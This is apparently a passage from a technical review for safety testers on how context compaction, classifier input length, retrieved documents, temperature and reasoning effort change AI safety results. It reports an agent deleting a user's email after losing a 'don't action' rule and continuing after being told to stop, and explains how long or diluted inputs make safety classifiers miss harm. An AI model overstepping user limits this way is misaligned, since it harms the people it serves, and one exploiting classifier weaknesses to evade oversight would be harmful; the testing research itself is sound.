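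Chen's 30% comes from summaries with a tight word limit, so it is not an estimate for typical products. When Chen raised the limit from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Violations also depended on which model wrote the summary. On the company-specific tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Testers should record the summarising model and its length limit as part of the inference configuration.

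### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started deleting her email. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she says she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she says lost the instruction.

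Yue herself attributed the agent's behaviour to compaction, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to do this. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but may have missed some. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

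Wang and colleagues tested the suspected mechanism with a gpt-oss-120b agent and a similar instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise deletion, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. The sessions used five versions of the message for each of 20 random seeds, so they are not 100 independent trials. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but it can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox.

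### How large the effect of context management can be

The clearest evidence of the size of the effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests capability rather than safety, using turn-based games whose rules the agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It reports a best score of 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

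These two scores come from different reasoning efforts, but the gap remains when effort is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Effort and harness also interact strongly. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness and less than 1 point in the other, so you would learn little about the effect of effort in one harness by sweeping it in the other.

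The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from summarising, because the harness also preserved the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI both preserved the reasoning and replaced truncation with summaries. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the lower score understated what the model could do in those products. Neither comparison shows whether an agent would follow a user's rules more or less often.

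### What to log

A tester should save the final input exactly as the harness sent it, because the raw history may contain a rule that the model never received. For each decision, the tester should record whether the rule was intact, weakened, attached to the wrong object or missing in that input. A text search can find an exact copy, but a person or a judge model has to assess a paraphrase. These labels also need checking, because when Chen had three AI judges assess whether rules had survived, pairs of judges agreed only 62% to 83% of the time, and one judge labelled every rule as dropped.

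The log should then record what the agent did, with separate entries for actions it proposed, actions the software blocked and actions that took effect. Refusals and malformed output also need their own labels. The inbox experiment shows why the tester needs both the state of the rule and the action:

| | Deleted email | Did not delete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the summary | 2 | 23 | 25 |
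| Rule missing | 28 | 47 | 75 |

The agent deleted email in 37% of sessions without the rule and 8% of sessions with it. Logging only the agent's actions would record 30 failures but not that most followed the loss of the rule. Counting every loss of the rule as a failure would give 75, although the agent deleted nothing in 47 of those sessions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions, even though the rule was in its input.

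## How input length changes the verdicts of safety classifiers

The harness also determines what text reaches the safety classifier, whose window may be shorter than the agent's. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small open classifiers that screen users' prompts, most classifiers accept only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time. The 18,000-token session with the invoice assistant would be more than eight times either limit.

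### Fitting a long input into a short window

The simplest way to handle a long input is to truncate it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines the effects of this on kNNGuard, a classifier that compares an input with stored examples. In one test, the classifier must decide whether an answer agrees with a passage. The passage comes first, so a 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens and in every longer one, and kNNGuard gave verdicts on answers it had not received. Even without the limit, a version that compares numerical summaries of each text performed at about chance level.

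A classifier can cover the whole input by processing it in pieces. *Chunking* cuts the text into consecutive pieces and classifies each one, but a cut may fall in the middle of a harmful passage. A *sliding window* makes the pieces overlap to avoid this. The stride is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 10,000-token input with a 4,096-token window and a 2,048-token stride. This takes four passes:

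| Pass | Tokens covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4,096 |
| 2 | 2,049 to 6,144 |
| 3 | 4,097 to 8,192 |
| 4 | 6,145 to 10,000 |

Suppose a harmful passage runs from token 4,000 to token 4,200. Truncating the input to its first 4,096 tokens would remove about half the passage, and chunks of that size would split it in two, but the second overlapping window contains all of it. With these settings, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens fits inside at least one window. This requires processing about 16,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for chunking and 4,096 for truncation. A 1,024-token window with a 512-token stride would need 19 passes.

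Because of the delay, the report recommends the sliding window mainly for monitoring that runs alongside the main system. Such monitoring would be too late for the invoice assistant, which might delete the folder before the verdict arrived. A window that fits within the model's input limit may also be longer than the texts the model was trained on. HaloGuard's training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long, less than a third of the window in the example.

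The software must then combine the verdicts, which is called pooling. HaloGuard flags the whole input if any window is unsafe, which is the same as comparing the highest window score with the threshold. Averaging the scores can miss harm that is confined to one place. If one window scores 0.95 and the other three score 0.05, the average is 0.275, below a threshold of 0.5.

Flagging an input when any of its windows is classified as unsafe gives each harmless input more chances of a false alarm. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in its benchmarks. If every window had that error rate and the errors were independent, the model would wrongly flag 16% of harmless inputs with four windows and 57% of those with 19. Overlapping windows share text, so the real rates should be lower, but they would still rise with length.

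People can exploit such limits to evade a classifier, so an operator needs to know how the software handles long inputs.

### An unsafe passage in neutral text

Long inputs can change a verdict even when the classifier receives all the text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded safe and unsafe passages from 17 safety benchmarks with English Wikipedia text, making inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. They varied the position of the passage and whether the Wikipedia text was on a related topic. They tested 13 classifiers at temperature 0, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results.

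*Unsafe recall* is the share of unsafe items that a classifier labels unsafe, and *safe recall* is the share of safe items it labels safe. The averages below use strict mode for the two classifiers that have it.

| | Unsafe recall at 0.25k words | 1k | 4k | 16k | 32k | Safe recall, 0.25k to 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 classifiers | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 85.7% to 86.4% |
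| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% to 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 67.2% to 77.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% to 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.8% to 100.0% |

More than half of the average loss occurred by 4,000 words, a length an agent can easily reach by reading a few files. The fall is similar when the loose modes are included, from 73.1% to 23.0%. The average declined steadily, but a few classifiers recovered slightly at the longest lengths.

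The stable safe recall is weak evidence that the classifiers handle long inputs well. ShieldGemma reached 100% safe recall at 32,000 words by labelling everything safe. Safe recall also rose as unsafe recall fell for most of the other classifiers, which is what happens when a model becomes more likely to answer "safe" whatever the input contains.

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were within three percentage points of each other on the shortest inputs. At 32,000 words, WildGuard flagged only 2 of 2,200 unsafe inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged more than two-thirds. WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,000 words, which fits easily in its context window. The longest inputs probably exceed that window, because its base model accepts about 32,000 tokens and English text usually has more tokens than words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is a larger model that reasons before it answers. Reasoning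 alone doesn't explain its smaller decline, because two smaller classifiers that also write out their reasoning lost 44 and 63 percentage points.

Some of WildGuard's errors came from outputs with no readable verdict, which Chen and colleagues count as wrong whichever answer was correct. At 32,000 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's had no readable verdict, which accounts for the drop in their safe recall. Unreadable outputs can't account for all the unsafe inputs that WildGuard missed. Even if every one of them had come from an unsafe input, WildGuard would still have labeled about 31% of the unsafe inputs "safe".

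The scoring rule is also stricter than a real deployment would be. Software that blocks every input whose verdict it can't read would stop the unsafe ones but also block harmless ones, while software that lets those inputs through would accept the harmless ones but miss the unsafe ones. A tester should therefore record unreadable outputs separately and apply the rule that the deployed software uses.

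The inputs in this study are artificial, and a real document with harmful content may contain more than one unsafe passage. But the effect also appeared with filler other than encyclopedia text. In a smaller test of six classifiers, unsafe recall fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Recall was also higher when the unsafe passage was at either end of the prompt than when it was further inside, by 31 points in prompts of 16,000 words and 7 points in the shortest prompts. A test that always puts the passage first would therefore overstate recall.

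### Dilution, attention and the margin

Adding filler makes an input longer and also reduces the share of it that is unsafe. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the length increased as before but the input remained entirely unsafe. Mean recall fell by 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 50.9 points in the main test. They conclude that the smaller share of unsafe text causes most of the decline in the main test.

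The control may understate the effect of length because repeating the passage makes it easier to find. A classifier that misses one copy can still find another. The remaining loss of 17.9 points shows that some classifiers fail on long inputs even without harmless text to distract them.

A language model uses *attention* to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. To see how dilution changes a verdict, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention went to the unsafe passage when each of six classifiers produced its verdict. Between the shortest and longest inputs, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while attention to the filler rose. The decision margin, here the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", shrank in all six models, and the verdict changed to "safe" where the margin fell below zero. Neither attention nor the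 margin showed this decline when copies of the passage filled the input.

After controlling for length, the researchers found correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall across 48 combinations of model and length. They acknowledge that these figures show consistency rather than causation. The 48 combinations are also not independent observations, because they come from only six models, each tested at eight lengths.

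Two interventions provide better evidence. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, recall on inputs of 8,000 words or more rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left only the same amount of random filler visible, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the text therefore helped only if the harmful part remained. The classifiers still labelled 24.0% of these unsafe inputs correctly without access to the passage, so some of the original 47.8% may have been correct by chance rather than through detection.

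In the other intervention, they multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads (the model's parallel attention units) that most consistently picked it out. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore influences the verdict, but it can only be part of the explanation, because the gain was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler.

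### What chunking recovers and what it costs

If dilution is the main problem, chunking should help, because a harmful passage makes up more of a short piece than of the whole input. Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring F1, which combines unsafe recall with precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). For inputs of 32,000 words, 256-word chunks raised the average F1 of six classifiers from 40.2 to 78.1. For inputs of about 250 words, chunking lowered average F1 slightly, from 82.7 to between 81.5 and 81.9.

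They then built a version that sets the chunk size based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. This raised the average score over five sets of long inputs from 61.8 to 83.6. A single fixed setting reached 82.2, so an operator can get nearly all the benefit without adapting the chunk size to each input. The improvement was about 40 points for two of the classifiers but zero for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust to length.

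Classifying a 32,000-word input in 256-word chunks takes 125 passes. A method that sharpens the most relevant attention heads uses less compute, close to the original amount, and gained 12.6 points, but it requires access to the model's internals.

The main test probably understates how many false alarms chunking causes. The researchers discarded any piece of Wikipedia filler that at least one of a group of classifiers marked unsafe. Those classifiers came from the same list as the models they tested. This screening helped keep harmful material out of the filler, but it also removed the harmless text most likely to trigger a false alarm. An operator should measure false alarms again on ordinary documents from the deployed system.

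Classifying a text one sentence at a time can produce many false alarms. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights on toxic, offensive and hateful sentences. Given one sentence at a time, Llama-3-8B found 98% of the toxic ones but also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, a rule that flags a text if the model flags any sentence would flag 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts, assuming independent errors.

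They also gave the models numbered lists of sentences, 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which were harmful. Recall fell as the lists grew. To test dilution directly, they kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, which lowered both recall and precision. The models estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones. A monitoring system that checked only the total number of flags might therefore appear to work while missing many of the harmful sentences.

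These models are older and smaller than current ones, and the lists were made of random, unrelated sentences. The study still supports the dilution explanation, using a different task and models that weren't trained as safety classifiers. The effect also appeared at lengths that fit within the models' context windows.

### When retrieved documents change the verdict

Many products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The classifier may receive the question alone or the question with the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared these two inputs for five classifiers: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, both prompted to act as classifiers. The study used 6,795 harmful questions and usually added five Wikipedia documents to each.

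Their flip rate compares verdicts with and without the documents, so it needs no correct labels. They did not subtract a repeat flip rate. When the classifiers judged questions, adding the documents flipped 3% to 24% of verdicts (10.9% on average). On average, 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the classifiers judged a model's responses, adding the documents flipped 5% to 15% of verdicts (8.4% on average), although the responses were unchanged. The researchers checked 150 of these flips by hand and found 64% were for the worse.

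A classifier's robustness on questions did not predict its robustness on responses. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, but on responses it had the lowest of the three Llama Guard models. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust on questions and the least robust on responses.

The classifiers flipped about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and most of those changes corrected false alarms. The documents therefore pushed verdicts toward "safe" for both harmless and harmful questions, which also made the classifiers miss more of the harmful ones. This matches the shift toward "safe" in *LongGuard*.

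The two studies' findings on length seem to conflict. She et al. found that adding one document caused most of the flips and that increasing the number to ten added few more. They conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. But dilution would also produce a large effect from the first document. A 20-word question is the whole input when it appears alone, but at most about a ninth of it once a 1,000-character document, the shortest in the collection, is added.

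Longer contexts can also cause more missed harm even when the flip rate barely changes, because a larger share of the flips are for the worse. For Llama Guard 3, that share rose from 50.4% with one document to 75.1% with ten, and for Llama Guard 4 it rose from 55.1% to 94.7%. If Llama Guard 3's flip rate were 10% at both lengths, the flips would almost cancel out with one document but would lower unsafe recall by 5 points with ten.

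Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five classifiers, it made a larger share of the flips on questions change the verdict for the worse. An operator who wants to judge the question alone should leave the documents out of the classifier's input instead of telling the classifier to ignore them.

### What the classifier is shown

Leaving out context can also cause a classifier to miss harm. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, wrote 24 cases in which an agent's usual cautious action becomes dangerous when the situation changes. In one, a process on a file server looks like a scheduled backup job, so the agent plans to log it and wait for human review. Then a monitor shows that the process has encrypted thousands of files in 90 seconds. Waiting is now harmful, but the plan to "log and wait" still looks safe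 without the monitor's report.

| Check | Text provided | Hazardous actions caught | Correct actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-expression filter | Action | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Action | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Judge with a fixed policy | Action | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Judge with the current situation | Action and state | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The regular-expression filter, which searches for fixed text patterns, caught all six openly destructive commands in a separate check, so its result of zero here doesn't mean it was broken. The most informative comparison is between the two judges, because they use the same language model with the same weights. Adding the state of the system to the input changed the result from 0 to 24. Any sweep should therefore vary what information the classifier receives.

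The sample is small, and even a perfect score on 24 independent cases is compatible with a true catch rate of about 88%. Choi and Kwon designed the cases so that the action alone would look harmless, which makes the zeros almost inevitable. They describe the perfect score as an upper bound because the judge received the same evidence as the agent. In practice, that evidence might be missing or buried in a long log.

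A classifier that receives only the proposed action may lack the fact that makes the action dangerous, while one that receives the full session may give that fact too little weight. Splitting the session into chunks doesn't solve this, because a rule from the start and a command from the end may never appear in the same chunk. For the invoice assistant, a sensible input would be the proposed command, the user's request and any rules about deletion, which would take a few hundred tokens. A sweep should compare this input with the action alone and with the full session on the same cases.

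### Thresholds, modes and published recall

A classifier's threshold is usually fixed, but its scores change with length. If dilution lowers the scores of unsafe inputs, a threshold that works on short text will miss more of them in long text. HaloGuard uses held-out data to set a separate threshold for each type of harm, but any threshold calibrated on short prompts still needs checking on long ones. The kNNGuard audit describes a related problem, in which the internal states that the classifier compares with stored examples shift as the input grows.

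Strict and loose modes act like two thresholds. Qwen3Guard can label an input safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe. These are the *LongGuard* results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B:

| | 0.25k words | 1k | 4k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall, strict | 87.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Unsafe recall, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
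| Unsafe items labelled controversial | 31.4% | 40.1% | 40.7% | 31.7% | 23.1% |
| False alarms, strict | 15.3% | 16.0% | 13.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |

The third row is the difference between the first two. It rises and then falls, which suggests that unsafe items first shift from "unsafe" to "controversial" and later from "controversial" to "safe". Strict mode catches them in the first stage, so at 4,000 words it retains 91% of its original recall, compared with 70% for loose mode. By 32,000 words, neither mode works well.

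The last row shows that false alarms become less common in long inputs. An operator who accepts a 15% false-alarm rate on short text could therefore lower the threshold for long text and recover some recall without exceeding that rate. The published figures don't show how much recall, because that depends on the full distribution of scores at each length. To find out, the operator could calibrate the threshold separately for each range of lengths and then measure recall and false alarms on new items.

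Published recall figures rarely show the effect of input length because the benchmarks use short text. HaloGuard's smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, whose average prompt lengths range from 11 to 131 words, according to statistics that Chen and colleagues compiled. That score can't show how the classifier would perform on a 4,000-word session.

Input length can also change how classifiers rank. WildGuard had higher unsafe recall than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 250 words but far lower recall at 4,000. If 70% of the unsafe inputs to a product had about 250 words, 20% had 4,000 and 10% had 16,000, then based on the *LongGuard* figures, overall recall would be 63% for WildGuard and 83% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. An operator who compared the two only on short-text recall would choose WildGuard, which would miss more than twice as many unsafe inputs.

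## Temperature, random seed and reasoning effort

A model's scores determine which decision it favours, but at any temperature above 0 the software can still draw the other one. The *softmax* formula, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the chance of this:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the options. If the only options are refusing and complying, the formula reduces to p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the decision margin. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead.

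Suppose refusing scores 2 points higher than complying.

| Temperature | Chance of refusing on one try | Chance of at least one compliance in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 88% | 72% |
| 2 | 73% | 96% |

The last column assumes independent tries, which could come from one user regenerating the answer ten times or ten users sending the same request. Fixing the random seed lets you repeat one of these tries, but its result may still be atypical.

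With two options, a higher temperature never changes which one is more likely. It moves both probabilities towards 50%, so the model also refuses more of the requests it tends to comply with. At a margin of −2, the model never refuses at temperature 0 but refuses 12% of the time at temperature 1.

### Refusals of more than one token

A model writes a refusal one token at a time, drawing each from many thousands of possible tokens. Refusals can open in many ways, and a first word such as "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer, so the chance of refusing is the total probability of all the continuations that amount to a refusal. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and one odd token can turn the rest of the response into nonsense. Many operators therefore use a filter such as top-p, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. The filter changes the effect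 of a given temperature, so anyone running a temperature sweep should record both settings.

In reasoning models, random sampling affects the reasoning before the visible answer begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) resampled reasoning one sentence at a time and found that, for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite decisions.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how many refusals persist at high temperatures. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, recorded which ones each model refused under greedy decoding, and then drew ten samples per prompt. At temperature 2.0, 84.0% to 97.9% of a model's greedy refusals remained coherent refusals, with an average of 91.9%. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

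If every prompt had the average 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. The measured figures are lower partly because incoherent text counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent answer, and probably also because the losses cluster on prompts that the model only narrowly refuses.

Howard and colleagues propose decoding greedily until it is clear whether the model is refusing. If it is, the method returns the greedy refusal; otherwise, it discards the attempt and samples as usual. This preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2.0. The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, because it treats the greedy decision as correct.

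Few products run at a temperature of 2.0. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) lists published default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 for four open reasoning models.

### Twenty configurations of four small models

The October 2026 revision of *The Instability of Safety* covers this more ordinary range. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in total. The table gives Larsen's flip rate, the share of requests whose label differed in at least one run.

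| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

In all four models, the largest change is between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so a low temperature is not a close substitute for 0. The values in the last column are higher partly because they cover 20 runs instead of five.

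Larsen also calculated how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matches the majority label of five runs at the same temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses at 1.0, it rose to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the five runs include the responses being tested.

The four models in the study have between 7 and 12 billion weights, so larger models may flip more or less often. The labels are also uncertain. Larsen's two AI judges both labelled responses from two of the models and agreed on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Keeping only the responses on which they agreed lowered the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing responses that really were borderline, rather than from removing judge errors. The judge noise described earlier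 accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

Unstable requests were also concentrated in one category, copyright. By Larsen's index, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Many of the flips may therefore reflect doubt about whether reproducing a text is harmful. The exact share is unclear because the category rates and the overall rate can't rest on the same labels. The rates for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable requests, but the overall rate for Llama 3.1 8B under its main judge implies only 125 across all categories.

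### Lower compliance at a higher temperature

Compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to help with the harmful request. If so, the low figure reflects lost ability.

The softmax formula allows another explanation that doesn't involve incoherence. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 on 90 requests and −0.5 on the other 10. At temperature 0, it complies with 10 of the 100. At temperature 1, it complies with each of the 10 62% of the time and each of the 90 1.8% of the time, or about 8 requests in total on average. Total compliance falls, but the model now has a small chance of answering each of the 90 requests it always refused at temperature 0. If those 90 are the more dangerous ones, the higher temperature makes the model less safe.

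### Testing at 0 and serving at 1

Suppose a model's logit for refusing exceeds its logit for complying by 0.2 on one request and by 10 on another. Both count as refusals in a test at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model would comply with the first request on 45% of tries and with the second about once in 22,000. Results at temperature 0 are repeatable because that setting suppresses the variation users will see at temperature 1.

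For each request, the share of runs that comply is more useful than a majority label, even if the label comes from runs at the temperature used in deployment. If a model complies with a request on 20% of tries, taking more samples makes a majority label of "refuse" more certain, but one in five users who send the request still gets an answer.

Repeated tries matter most for requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Larsen found at least one compliant response for 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs. For these pairs, the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two. The calculation pools all four temperatures and leaves out requests with no compliant response in 20 runs, although models may still occasionally comply with them.

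An operator can make the product match a test run at temperature 0 by serving it at temperature 0 too, but this makes its output less varied, and some reasoning models don't support that setting. Otherwise, the test has to use the product's temperature and several seeds.

### When more reasoning prevents harm

More reasoning brings the largest safety gains on tasks in which the model has to work out that an action is harmful.

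*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 such tasks for computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine the two pages to recognize the danger. Each task also has a harmless version that differs in a single fact, such as the water temperature. The server logs whether the agent confirmed the booking, so no AI judge is needed.

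The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without thinking and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. The models completed at least 91.8% of the harmless twin tasks, so lost ability can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues report a temperature of 0.2 for these agents in both modes. They ran each task once per configuration, but a second run of one model gave rates within 2 percentage points of the first.

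Reasoning did not reliably stop an agent from taking a harmful action, even when the agent noticed the conflict. In 81% to 87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent wrote down the conflict in its reasoning and confirmed the booking anyway. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction lowered the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% across the general-purpose models.

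This is consistent with *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, where GPT-oss-120b did better with higher reasoning effort when it had to piece together harmful requests.

### When it shifts the balance instead

The evidence is less favourable for requests whose harm is more apparent from the prompt. Ri and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking in four open models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts and 32 responses to each prompt in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority label, and no model improved on both kinds of prompt. Among the prompts whose label changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards compliance, giving fewer mistaken refusals but more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts.

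One reason may be that the model has largely settled the decision before it writes any reasoning. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Given one response of each kind, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations rarely changed the decision.

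These results don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. An agent that must combine two pages can't make an informed decision until it has done so, whereas a chat model receives the whole request at once. This explanation for the difference is untested because the two studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of task at several effort levels.

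More reasoning can also make a model more likely to answer harmless questions that it should decline. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested this by turning thinking on in four models and keeping all other settings the same. Accuracy on answerable questions rose, but the models also answered more of the questions they should have declined.

### What else changes with the effort setting

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, compared Qwen3 models of different sizes with thinking on and off. Thinking made the middle sizes safer but raised risk in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, and in the largest, with 235 billion. They attribute the increase in the largest model to a tendency to help regardless of risk. But they ran the open models with "recommended settings", which can differ between modes, so the temperature may have changed along with the thinking. The evidence that thinking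 raises risk in large models also comes from a single model.

The finding for mid-sized models seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B, possibly because the prompts differ. Most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts disguise the request, while Gao and colleagues used a broad collection of harmful questions.

Even at a fixed temperature, turning thinking on or off may change more than the amount of reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", notes that the thinking switch and the effort levels of the gpt-oss models also change the template or system prompt around the request. It therefore bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on token budgets, keeping the weights and template fixed.

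Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at between 20% and 100% of its natural length and made the model answer from that point. In three models, more reasoning tended to raise compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered compliance with harmful prompts but raised mistaken refusals. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

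### Classifiers that reason before a verdict

Two studies suggest that safety classifiers gain little from long reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers with one-sentence reasoning did about as well as those with longer reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared classifiers built from the same base model and reports that reasoning before the verdict may add no accuracy. It concludes that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins, much as Ri and colleagues found for refusals.

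These comparisons can help an operator choose a classifier, but they are less useful for predicting the effect of changing the effort setting on one already in use. *Safety Through Reasoning* shortened the reasoning by fine-tuning the models on shorter examples, which changed their weights. A classifier trained to reason at length might do worse if an operator cut its reasoning short.

### Token limits and missing verdicts

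Servers often apply one token limit to the reasoning and the answer together. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and the reasoning needs 1,200, the output stops before the verdict. Raising the reasoning effort without raising the limit makes these cutoffs more common, and they are likely to affect the hardest cases most because those take the most reasoning.

The scoring rule determines how a missing verdict is counted. If an unfinished output contains neither refusal wording nor harmful content, a scorer that searches for refusals may record it as compliance, and one that searches for harmful content may record it as safe. The same output can therefore look like a flip in either direction.

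Consider an invented test of a safety classifier on 1,000 unsafe commands:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe | 800 | 760 |
| Labelled safe | 190 | 40 |
| No verdict | 10 | 200 |
| Unsafe recall, missing verdicts excluded | 81% | 95% |
| Share stopped if the software allows commands without a verdict | 80% | 76% |
| Share stopped if the software blocks them | 81% | 96% |

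Higher effort looks better in two of the last three rows and worse in the other. As with unreadable verdicts, blocking also stops harmless commands, so the tester needs the same counts for harmless commands.

A limit on an agent's steps can make results misleading in the same way. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low effort and 0.2% at high effort. But in 93% of the high-effort runs, it looped until it reached the 40-step limit. The lower rate reflects how rarely the agent finished and is not evidence that it had become more careful.

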